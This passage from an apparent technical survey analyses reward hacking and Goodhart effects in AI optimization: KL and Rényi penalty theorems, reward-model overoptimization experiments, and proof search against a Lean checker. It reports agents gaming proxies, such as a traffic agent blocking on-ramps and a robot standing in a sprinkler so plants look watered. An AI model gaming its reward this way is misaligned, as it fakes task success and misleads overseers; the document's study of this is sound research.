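Policies like this would be hard to detect by sampling. An auditor who drew 10,000 outputs from the version with t = 1,000,000 would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one extreme outcome.

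### A bar on the average

Theorem 1 matters for threshold criteria that apply to averages. Suppose a verifier accepts any policy whose average U is provably at least 16, and the designers ask for the accepted policy closest to the baseline. With the tail above, no closest policy exists, because a larger t always gives a closer policy that still passes. The policy with t = 1,000,000, for example, is closer than the one with t = 1,000, and both pass. A searcher that follows the instruction more strictly does anything unusual less often, and only those rare occasions bring its average up to 16. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's mixtures exploit averages in a similar way.

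If every plan must clear 16, this no longer works, because about 99 in 100 plans from the first policy fall short. The policy closest to the baseline is then the baseline restricted to accepted plans, which is the random searcher from the earlier sections.

### What happens to the intended value

Theorem 1 describes only U. The effect on V depends on what the outputs beyond t are like and on the tails of V.

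According to Theorem 2, if a quantity is light-tailed under the baseline, a limit on KL divergence also limits its mean, which approaches its baseline value as the divergence goes to zero. For a normal variable, a divergence of D can move the mean by at most √(2D) standard deviations. If V is normal, the policy with t = 1,000 can shift V's mean by at most 0.55 standard deviations, and the one with t = 1,000,000 by at most 0.024. Both policies raise U by 15, so almost all of the second policy's gain is error.

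Corollary 1 combines the theorems for the case where V is light-tailed, errors make U heavy-tailed, and the penalty is severe enough to push the divergence towards zero. Average U can then go to infinity while average V approaches a value no higher than the baseline's. Unlike the threshold theorems, this result doesn't require X and V to be independent.

The limit on V also helps the designers, since a policy with tiny divergence from the baseline can't do much harm on average when V is light-tailed in both directions. But when losses are heavy-tailed, Theorem 1 applies to them, so a policy could have an enormous average loss however close to the baseline it has to stay. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same results, therefore offers no guarantee when V is heavy-tailed.

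One commenter on the post expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, and concluded that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". According to a more pessimistic comment in the thread, if error and utility are dependent, the result depends mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme error are, and an outcome that people overestimate by ten trillion points is unlikely to be good.

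### Theorem 3: the same result for language models

A language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its developers penalize divergence token by token. Theorem 3 extends the result to this case, provided that each action has only one possible outcome and the reward depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions because choosing a token always adds it to the end of the text, and the reward model scores the finished answer.

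The proof multiplies the probability of every answer that scores above t by one common factor, and the probability of every other answer by another. Answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the new and original distributions is the same for answers as for scores, and the numbers from Theorem 1 still apply. The new policy chooses each token with the probability that it would come next in an answer drawn from the new distribution. The per-token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole answer, so the expected penalty is just as small.

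### Theorem 4 and its missing condition

Theorem 4 is meant to be reassuring. As printed, it assumes that X and V are both light-tailed, that V has no upper bound, and that U has a continuous distribution. Its conclusion is that the best policy's average V goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The printed statement of Theorem 4 omits the condition that X and V are independent. The paper's discussion says the theorem requires this condition, and the forum post includes it.

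The statement is false without independence. If V is normal and X = -2V, then U = -V, and maximizing U drives V towards minus infinity. Designers would notice such a proxy immediately, but they could miss the previous section's noisy band, where errors occur only when V lies between -3 and -2. That example meets all the stated conditions, and its proxy has a correlation of 0.96 with V. The best policy has an average V of about 1.0 at β = 1 and 1.6 at β = 1/2, but the average falls to about -1.9 at β = 1/3 and approaches -2 as β goes to zero.

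The paper's short proof fails as well. It splits the outcomes at the median of U and relies on the claim that the average V is at least half the average V below the median plus half the overall average V. It then lets β go to zero and sets the second term to infinity. But that term is half of the quantity whose growth the theorem is meant to prove, so the proof is circular. Rearranging the inequality shows only that the average V is at least as high as the average V below the median.

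When V and X are independent, a direct argument works in many cases. The factor e^(U/β) splits into a part that depends on V and a part that depends on X, so the best policy reweights V exactly as it would if there were no error. As β falls, the weight moves to higher values of V, and since V has no upper bound, its average grows without limit. For a standard normal V, the average is 1/β.

Even this argument assumes that a best policy exists at every β, which light tails alone do not ensure. Suppose V is standard normal and an independent error X has the tail e^(-x). The average of e^(X/β) is then infinite for β ≤ 1, so no best policy exists. For β > 1 the average V is 1/β, which never reaches 1. With the same error, the average V also approached 1 as the threshold rose. Theorem 4 therefore holds when X and V are independent and both tails fall faster than every exponential, as normal tails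 do.

### Would training find such a policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 show that policies with low divergence and enormous U exist, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training finds them. They think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence are more likely to both go to infinity, which might allow V to grow too.

The example with the tail 1/x³ supports the first part of their guess. A searcher that can reach outcomes above one million has little reason to produce them rarely. If it produced only those outcomes, the average U would be 1.5 million and the divergence would be ln(10¹⁸), or about 41 nats, so at β = 1 the penalty would hardly matter. But this policy is the same as setting a threshold of one million, so if the error is independent of a light-tailed V and accounts for the heavy tail, Theorem 5 implies that the average V is close to the baseline's.

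A weak searcher that learns only from the model's own outputs would struggle to find a score above 1,000, because the starting policy produces one only once in a billion draws. A searcher that can work out which outputs would score highly does not have to find one by chance.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a simple way to reach a high U at low divergence. The searcher draws n options from the baseline. With probability 1/ln n it keeps the best one, and otherwise it picks one at random. Suppose the baseline has the tail e^(-√x), which is heavy but much lighter than a power law. This method then raises the average U by about 15 when n is a million and by about 29 when n is a trillion. The divergence from the baseline stays below 1 nat in both cases. The method takes many attempts but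 requires no understanding of the options.

Kwa and colleagues consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in some arrangements. In one, developers pass the average reward through a bounded function before subtracting the penalty. Because this limits the reward to be gained, the searcher does best by reducing the divergence, which returns V to its baseline value. In another, developers cap the divergence. Kwa and colleagues illustrate why V would suffer there with an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme each exploit is. Once average U is large, the AI can make its exploits more extreme and stay under the cap by lowering quality, which reduces U much less than exploiting less often would.

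These arguments depend on heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues' own measurements suggest that current reward models are light-tailed.

Some developers have also stopped using the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training runs that succeeded without it, and developers who argued that large divergence is acceptable when it supports better reasoning. The paper describes a KL limit as a "last-resort hedge" because the limit restricts how far a policy can move but doesn't fix the proxy.

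### Bounded rewards

Capping scores doesn't change which individual plans clear a threshold, but it limits how much one rare outcome can add to an average. If U lies between 0 and 25, a divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise its average by at most about 0.3.

Capping rewards can also change the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares and is rewarded with its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for the size of huge gains and losses. Suppose a strategy earns 1 on 499 days out of 500 and loses 1,000 on the other day, for an average loss of about 1 a day. With daily rewards clipped to between -1 and 1, its average reward is +0.996, so it would clear a threshold of 0.9.

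Clipping extreme values does no harm if they are errors in the proxy, but it does harm if they are part of V, as they are for the trader. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to the same range in every game.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

KL divergence averages the logarithm of P(s)/Q(s). The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · (P(s)/Q(s) - 1) = Σ Q(s) · (P(s)/Q(s) - 1)².

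The policy with t = 1,000 makes extreme outcomes ten million times more likely than the baseline does. KL divergence uses the logarithm of this ratio, ln(10⁷) ≈ 16, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself.

A limit on chi-squared limits the gain in average U. Let μ be the baseline mean of U. Then

E_P[U] - E_Q[U] = Σ Q(s) · (P(s)/Q(s) - 1) · (U(s) - μ),

because subtracting μ changes nothing when both sets of probabilities add up to 1. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of products is at most

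√( χ²(P‖Q) · Var_Q(U) ).

In the example, the baseline variance of U is 0.75, so any policy that raises the mean by 15 must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 15² / 0.75 = 300. The construction in Theorem 1 has a much larger divergence, about (c/t)² / Q(U > t) = c²t. This is 100,000 at t = 1,000 and 100 million at t = 1,000,000, so the same gain now requires a larger divergence as t increases.

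The bound gives no limit if the baseline variance is infinite. For example, if P(U > x) = 1/x^1.5, the mean is 3 but the variance is infinite. The same construction with c = 10 raises the mean by about 30, and its chi-squared divergence is about c²/√t, which is 0.1 at t = 1,000,000 and 0.0001 at t = 10¹². A searcher can therefore evade a chi-squared penalty in the same way as a KL penalty.

### Which penalties survive which tails

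KL and chi-squared belong to one family, the Rényi divergences. The divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

D_α(P‖Q) = ln( Σ Q(s) · (P(s)/Q(s))^α ) / (α - 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Higher orders penalize large ratios more.

By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, a limit on D_α bounds the gain in average U if |U| raised to the power α/(α - 1) has a finite average under the baseline. For a power law 1/x^a with a > 1, this requires α > a/(a - 1). For smaller α, the construction from Theorem 1 can raise average U without limit while keeping D_α within its limit. The table lists whether a limit on each penalty also limits average U.

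| Baseline tail of U | KL | Chi-squared (order 2) | Order 4 | Cap on the largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(-x) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| e^(-√x) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/x³ | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/x^1.5 | no | no | yes | yes |

The last column gives the quantilizer's guarantee, which holds for any tail with a finite mean. Always keeping the best of n baseline samples gives similar protection, since it makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the baseline. The recipe from Zhang and colleagues is dangerous because it lets n grow without limit while using best-of-n sampling more rarely.

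Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on U for every order above 1, provided the tail is no heavier than e^(-(x/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This covers e^(-√x) but not power-law or lognormal tails. The bound includes a constant that remains when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but doesn't show that a small divergence means a small gain.

They also compared the penalties by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the intended value. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to a power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. A power of 8, for example, turns scores of 2 and 4 into 256 and 65,536. Under the KL penalty, the larger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. They saw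 a similar pattern when they trained a model to find token sequences that exploit a reward model, though there the heavy tails came from the exploits themselves.

The comparison somewhat favours the higher orders. Every run used the same coefficient, β = 1, and the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so a higher order also meant a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might have postponed the collapse.

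### From a limit on U to a guarantee about V

Limiting the gain in U prevents inflated scores but does not ensure any gain in V. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a result that does connect the two. Let r be the correlation between U and V under the baseline, σ_U and σ_V their baseline standard deviations, and ΔU and ΔV the changes in their averages. For any policy that never does anything the baseline never does,

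ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔU/σ_U - √((1 - r²) · χ²) ).

The proof scales both quantities to mean 0 and variance 1 under the baseline, then subtracts r times V from U. The remainder has variance 1 - r². By Cauchy-Schwarz, it can contribute at most √((1 - r²) · χ²) to the gain in U, and any gain beyond that must come from V.

With r = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the remainder can contribute at most 0.6 standard deviations. If U has risen by 0.9, V must have risen by at least 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. If U has risen by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so V may have fallen.

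The theorem requires only finite variances, not independence or light tails. A high correlation on ordinary data, which gave little reassurance in the previous section, gives a usable guarantee here because the formula also accounts for how far the policy has moved. Heavy tails make r harder to estimate, since a few rare values may dominate the variance and be missing from the sample. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that in some environments the bound can stay at or below zero even though a better policy exists, so the designers could avoid harm but would have no proof of improvement.

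The formula also sets the penalty strength to σ_U · √(1 - r²), so the penalty is stronger when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

### Where the policy ends up

For an agent that acts over many steps, the theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, which record how much time a policy spends in each situation and what it does there, with later steps counting for less. The usual penalty compares only the policies' action probabilities in each situation.

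Small differences in action can add up over many steps, as they do for an agent that quantilizes at every move. Suppose the baseline has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and a new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their choices is about 0.004 nats per step. After 100 steps, the chance of having left the safe state is 63% for the baseline and 87% for the new policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a broad class of penalties on actions, including KL and chi-squared, cannot guarantee an improvement in V. For any penalty strength, there is an environment where some policy scores higher than the baseline on the penalized objective but lower on V.

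They tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and an agent with no penalty blocked the on-ramps with its cars to keep the motorway fast. In the glucose simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato plant appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

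| Setting | Baseline | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | -2.28 | -57.38 | -1.33 | -1.25 | -1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | -12.26 | -29.57 | -12.20 | -11.73 | -11.17 |
| Glucose | -72.6 | -599.0 | -73.4 | -48.9 | -47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

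Occupancy penalties helped most in the glucose simulation, where the action penalty left patients no better off than the baseline did. Chi-squared slightly beat KL in most settings, but in the language model the difference was within the variation between runs. These results use the best coefficient for each penalty, and developers who could not observe V would have no direct way to pick it.

The language-model row repeats the KL figure because the action and occupancy penalties are equivalent there. When a model writes a single answer, only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so comparing token choices amounts to comparing the resulting texts. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as models hold longer conversations and use tools. Kwa and colleagues add that measuring KL divergence over occupancy instead of actions does not solve the heavy-tail problem, since their theorem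 applies to both.

All of these penalties require knowing or estimating how likely the searcher is to produce each output. Developers can read those probabilities from a language model they are training. For occupancy measures, Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate the divergence with a second network that learned to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. A verifier that receives only one finished plan from an unknown proposer can estimate how likely the dispatcher would have been to write that plan, but not how often the proposer would submit it.

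## Experiments on learned scores

How well a threshold or a penalty works depends on how the errors in its score behave. To estimate these errors in real reward models, researchers need a second, more accurate measure of quality. Some use a much larger reward model, and others use problems whose answers a program can check.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard instead of human judges. They marked the answer with the higher gold score in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. The gold score corresponds to V and the proxy score to U.

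The experiments used two methods to search for high proxy scores. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In full optimization, the model is trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy score, in most runs without a KL penalty. Neither method uses a threshold, but best-of-n is close to using a threshold that one answer in n passes. Its KL divergence from the model's usual output is ln n - (n - 1)/n nats, which for large n is almost one nat less than the threshold's ln n.

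Let d be the square root of the divergence. The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: d(α - βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α - β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the search method and the proxy. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at n ≈ 150 with a gain of 1. At n = 60,000 the gain is 0.66, and beyond about 24 million the winning answer would be worse than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on a run up to n = 60,000.

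The decline was gentler for larger proxies, because β fell smoothly as they grew. More labels also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare different kinds of searcher. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

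They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. If the only problem were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but it did not. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Selection then reaches answers so long that extra length no longer helps. The experiments do not capture errors in the gold model itself, such as a preference for answers that only look good to people.

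Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They ran best-of-n up to 8,192 on 128 prompts and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, ln M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for √(ln M) over ln M. Growth was still slow when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

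They also derived a limit. Suppose gold scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers suits any given prompt. A policy that learns about quality only from M comparisons, and diverges from the baseline by K nats, can gain at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

With p = 1, the ceiling is about 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. Further search brings no more gain past a divergence of about ln(pM), which for a threshold corresponds to accepting about one answer in pM.

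### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same rise and fall in settings without a language model. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, and gave each a random true reward. For each world, they made ten proxies by blending the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, and they increased the optimization pressure on each proxy until it was almost fully optimized. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they sampled the worlds and proxies, so it does not estimate how often the pattern occurs with learned scores.

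Their explanation treats a policy's occupancy measure as a point in space, with one coordinate for how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. An optimizer that climbs the proxy by the steepest route moves straight in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then slides along the face. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, the straight movement always raises the true reward, but the slide may lower it.

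The earlier example of two goods that share a pool of 20 has the same geometry, with x as the proxy and x + 2y as the intended value. The optimizer can raise x freely up to the limit at x = 10. Beyond that, each added unit of x removes a unit of y, so the intended value falls by 1.

Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule from this picture and prove that it avoids the decline. If the designers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, then a step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is certain to raise the true reward when φ + θ ≤ 90°. φ never decreases during the climb, so the optimizer can stop the first time this condition fails. In the example, θ is about 63°, so steps of up to about 27° are safe. The first stretch is at 0° and the slide is at 45°, so the rule stops the optimizer at x = 10, where the intended value peaks.

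The rule has to protect every possible true reward within the angle θ, so it may stop while the actual true reward is still rising. It also requires a limit on θ, just as a proof that U ≥ c requires a limit on X before it implies anything about V.

### The tails of reward models

The true reward fell in these worlds without any random error, so a decline doesn't require a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure whether learned scores have one anyway. They looked at the tail of U, because a light-tailed U strongly suggests a light-tailed X. U could still be light-tailed with a heavy-tailed X if V also had a heavy tail and the two cancelled out, which they consider unusual.

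The experiments used two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts that the language model Llama 7B-chat generated from five random starting tokens. These tests involved sampling without selection.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the natural logarithms of the results. If the tail is 1/xᵃ, the estimate is close to 1/a for any k that stays within the tail, so a plot of the estimate against k has a flat stretch. If the tail is light, the estimate keeps falling as k shrinks. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that a small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k brings in ordinary values that do not follow the power law.

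The Hill estimate also depends on where zero is. If the top score is 10 and the cut-off score is 5, the top score contributes ln 2, or 0.69. Adding 100 to every score reduces this to 0.05. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change which answer wins. A Hill estimate is therefore less informative about reward scores than about a quantity with a natural zero, such as wealth.

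The Llama texts had roughly normal scores, and their Hill plot had no flat stretch. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They included an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a tail of 1/x⁵, but it fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues judged this consistent with a light tail and gave more weight to the Llama texts, which are a more realistic baseline than random tokens.

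A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about anything rarer than one text in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring text directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. This method repeatedly swaps tokens for others that the reward model's gradients suggest will score better. The best text it found scored 2.24, while texts generated by Llama averaged about -0.33.

Suppose a policy produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise writes as Llama does. Llama would produce the text with probability e^(-1339.7), so the divergence is

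0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and the average score rises by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. (The formula in the paper has the Llama average as +0.33, which would make the gain 0.019, but the paper's stated result matches -0.33.) For the same 13.35 nats, a threshold could keep only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's texts. If the scores are normal, that would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. Exploits like this one are therefore a very expensive way to raise the score, whereas Theorem 1 needs exploits that are cheap.

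Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that a stronger search would find extreme scores that are easy to reach, because their method examined a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described commonly used open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, so they had to create heavy tails artificially to compare penalties. They thought rare extreme scores could arise when prompts change or a reward model is badly calibrated.

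### Why the gold score fell anyway

The theorems predict no decline under strong optimization if error is light-tailed and independent of V. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had found a decline with every method they tried.

Kwa and colleagues think that the error depends on V. Optimizing for high error may activate features of the proxy that are bad by the true standard, such as padding that a reward model scores as thoroughness. They also suggest that better search methods might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed error while the open ones do not.

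More recent experiments help to separate these explanations because they measure the quality of the top-scoring answers as well as the distribution of scores. If the error is independent of V, a random accepted option is never worse on average than a random baseline option, however heavy the error's tail (see the section on rising thresholds). The same is true of the option picked by best-of-n. So if a score picks answers that are worse on average than random ones, its error must depend on V.

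### Best-of-n on newer reward models

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, begin with an identity. Rank a language model's possible answers to a prompt by score, with u running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The average quality of the best-of-n answer is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n-1) du.

The weight n·u^(n-1) concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, almost half of it falls on the top 1% of answers. The choice of answer depends only on how the scores rank, so stretching the high scores into a heavy tail would not change which answer is chosen. Quality can fall as n rises only if Q decreases over some range of u.

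A small search is also unlikely to reveal a defect far out in the tail. Suppose quality is measured as the share of correct answers, and the score is wrong only about the top 1 in 10,000 answers. This error can change the result by at most 0.3 percentage points with n = 32, but by up to 63 points with n = 10,000.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point. This is too strong, since Gui and colleagues show only that it has no more turning points than Q. Suppose answers are correct if they rank in the top 10% but not the top 1%, or in the top 0.01%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n then picks a correct answer 9% of the time at n = 1, 70% at n = 20, 10% at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000. So designers who see quality start to fall can't be sure that a larger search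 would lower it further.

The same 2025 paper tested a remedy called soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Setting λ = 0 gives a random answer, and a very large λ gives the best-scoring one. In the first test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the scores so that the proxy was wrong only for the few per cent of answers it scored highest. Quality under plain best-of-n rose and then collapsed as n grew. When the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ did about 10% better from n ≈ 50 onwards. The second test used a gold model, small proxies with 44 million parameters, and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs quality peaked and then declined, and adjusting n or λ avoided the decline. Finding the right setting requires some true scores, at least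 for a one-time calibration.

Gui and colleagues used problems with checkable answers instead of a gold model. In one set of tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems and to a set of primary-school problems. Four reward models then scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline up to n = 256.

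The one clear decline came when a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers to the competition problems. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. The decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual chat format and blanked out the question, so missing information cannot fully explain it. They suspect that the change of format was partly responsible. If so, the error came partly from giving the reward model input unlike its training data, as in extremal Goodhart.

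A larger test used public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks and 13 learned reward models, or 65 combinations. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse on average than a random answer. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked when the model picked from n = 2 answers and was 6 points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models did worse than a random pick even with only two answers to choose from. By n = 32, Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B had each lowered the share of correct programs by 17 points, and Nemotron-340B had lowered it by 8 points.

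These three cases cannot come from independent error, however heavy its tail. They support the explanation that Kwa and colleagues favoured, at least for code. Starling-7B is also the same size and from the same family as the reward model whose scores for Llama's texts looked normal. The spread of the top scores was a poor warning sign. Gui and colleagues measured how well it predicted when limiting n improved results on held-out data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.36, while ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97 and the average quality of the top-scoring answers scored 0.98.

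A score can rank pairs of answers accurately and still be a poor guide for selecting the best one. In artificial data, Gui and colleagues gave the score a normally distributed error with a larger variance when true quality was low. In the most extreme case, best-of-n at n = 512 did worse than choosing at random. In one of the settings where quality declined, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

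The other 59 combinations showed no decline, but a stronger search might still produce one. With 32 answers per prompt, the tests provide almost no information about the top 1%. In the artificial data, some heavy-tailed errors produced no decline up to n = 512, even though the theory guarantees one eventually. All of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here use openly available models, so they do not show how leading AI companies' private reward models would behave.

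### Picking at random from the top

Gui and colleagues' data also cover selection by threshold. Their "tail excess" is the average quality of the answers above a chosen rank, minus the average quality of all answers. This is the average gain from choosing at random among the answers above that rank, as a quantilizer does, though they present it as a warning sign for best-of-n and not as a test of quantilizers.

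For the top eighth, the gain was negative only in the six code combinations. For the top 1% of the competition mathematics answers, it was 5 points with Tulu and 8 with the Skywork reward model when both saw the question, and -3 with Tulu when it saw only the answer. A quantilizer therefore has no special protection when the score is misleading throughout the top fraction it samples from. Its guarantee still holds but isn't much use here. If the language model gets 30% of programs wrong, the limit on the failure rate for the top eighth is 8 × 30% = 240%. The guarantee is useful only for failures much rarer than one in eight under the baseline.

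An appendix to *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) shows when a looser criterion helps. A language model wrote 50 answers to each problem from GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and two reward models ranked them. The paper gives the share of correct answers among the top 1, 5, 10 and 25, which is the chance that a random pick from each group is correct.

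| Random pick from | GSM8K, stronger reward model | GSM8K, weaker | MATH, stronger | MATH, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 of 50 (2%) | 84.6% | 80.8% | 51.7% | 43.8% |
| Top 5 (10%) | 84.5% | 81.9% | 51.1% | 45.8% |
| Top 10 (20%) | 83.8% | 82.1% | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| Top 25 (50%) | 81.8% | 81.1% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

With the stronger reward model, each tightening of the criterion improved the results. With the weaker one, an answer picked at random from the top 20% beat the top answer on both sets of problems, by 3.1 points on MATH. Chance might explain the small differences on GSM8K. The paper included these figures to compare the two reward models, not to test satisficing.

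A quantilizer that keeps a fixed fraction may therefore do better than a maximizer when the score is poor, and worse when the score is good. Gui and colleagues tried to combine these benefits by limiting n only where held-out data showed that the top-scoring answers were bad. Compared with always using n = 32, this raised the share of correct answers by 0.9 points across all 65 combinations and by 9 points in the six bad ones. Soft best-of-n did about as well. Both methods need checked answers from the same task, so they can't help when nobody can tell good answers from bad.

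The searchers in these experiments optimized only for a high score. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 models to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that are.

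## Observed systems that search until a checker accepts

Many working AI systems search until a program accepts the result, so they show how threshold criteria behave outside controlled experiments. An accepted result can disappoint because the specification was faulty, so the result meets the formal criterion but not the intention behind it. It can also disappoint because a flawed checker passed something that doesn't meet even the formal criterion. Some accepted results only look wrong because they are extreme, but are what people asked for. The threshold argument assumes a sound verifier, so it doesn't cover flaws in the checker, which are common in practice and easy to confuse with faulty specifications.

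### Proofs for a proof checker

The closest match to the suggester-verifier agents is a system that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and proofs are code. Lean's compiler checks every step, so mathematicians can accept a proof without trusting whatever wrote it.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind. It starts with a Lean file that states a theorem and has a placeholder for the proof. A language model edits the file, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again until the file compiles with no placeholders left. A separate program confirms that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof adds no forbidden axioms.

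The team ran the system on 353 open problems from an online catalogue of more than 1,200 posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the open problems in the catalogue with Lean versions in a public repository by early February 2026. The system proved 9 of them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The team counted an OEIS proof only if a manual review found that the formal statement was correct and that nobody had proved the conjecture before.

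Here U is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of the formal statement, and V is 1 if the intended question now has an answer. The error X is 1 if the proof is valid but the formal statement is wrong. This happened at first with two of the nine Erdős problems because of the word "density".

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. For some sets, this share never settles. Numbers with an odd number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers up to 999 and about 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The set has no natural density, but its lower density is about 9% and its upper density about 91%. Whether it has "positive density" depends on which of these three densities the term refers to.

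AlphaProof Nexus found proofs for Erdős problems 125 and 741(i) with density read as natural density. The wording then changed to lower density for the first and upper density for the second, and the system solved both revised versions. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The system solved a version in which the functions take real values, and Green then explained that he had meant complex values. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved that it works.

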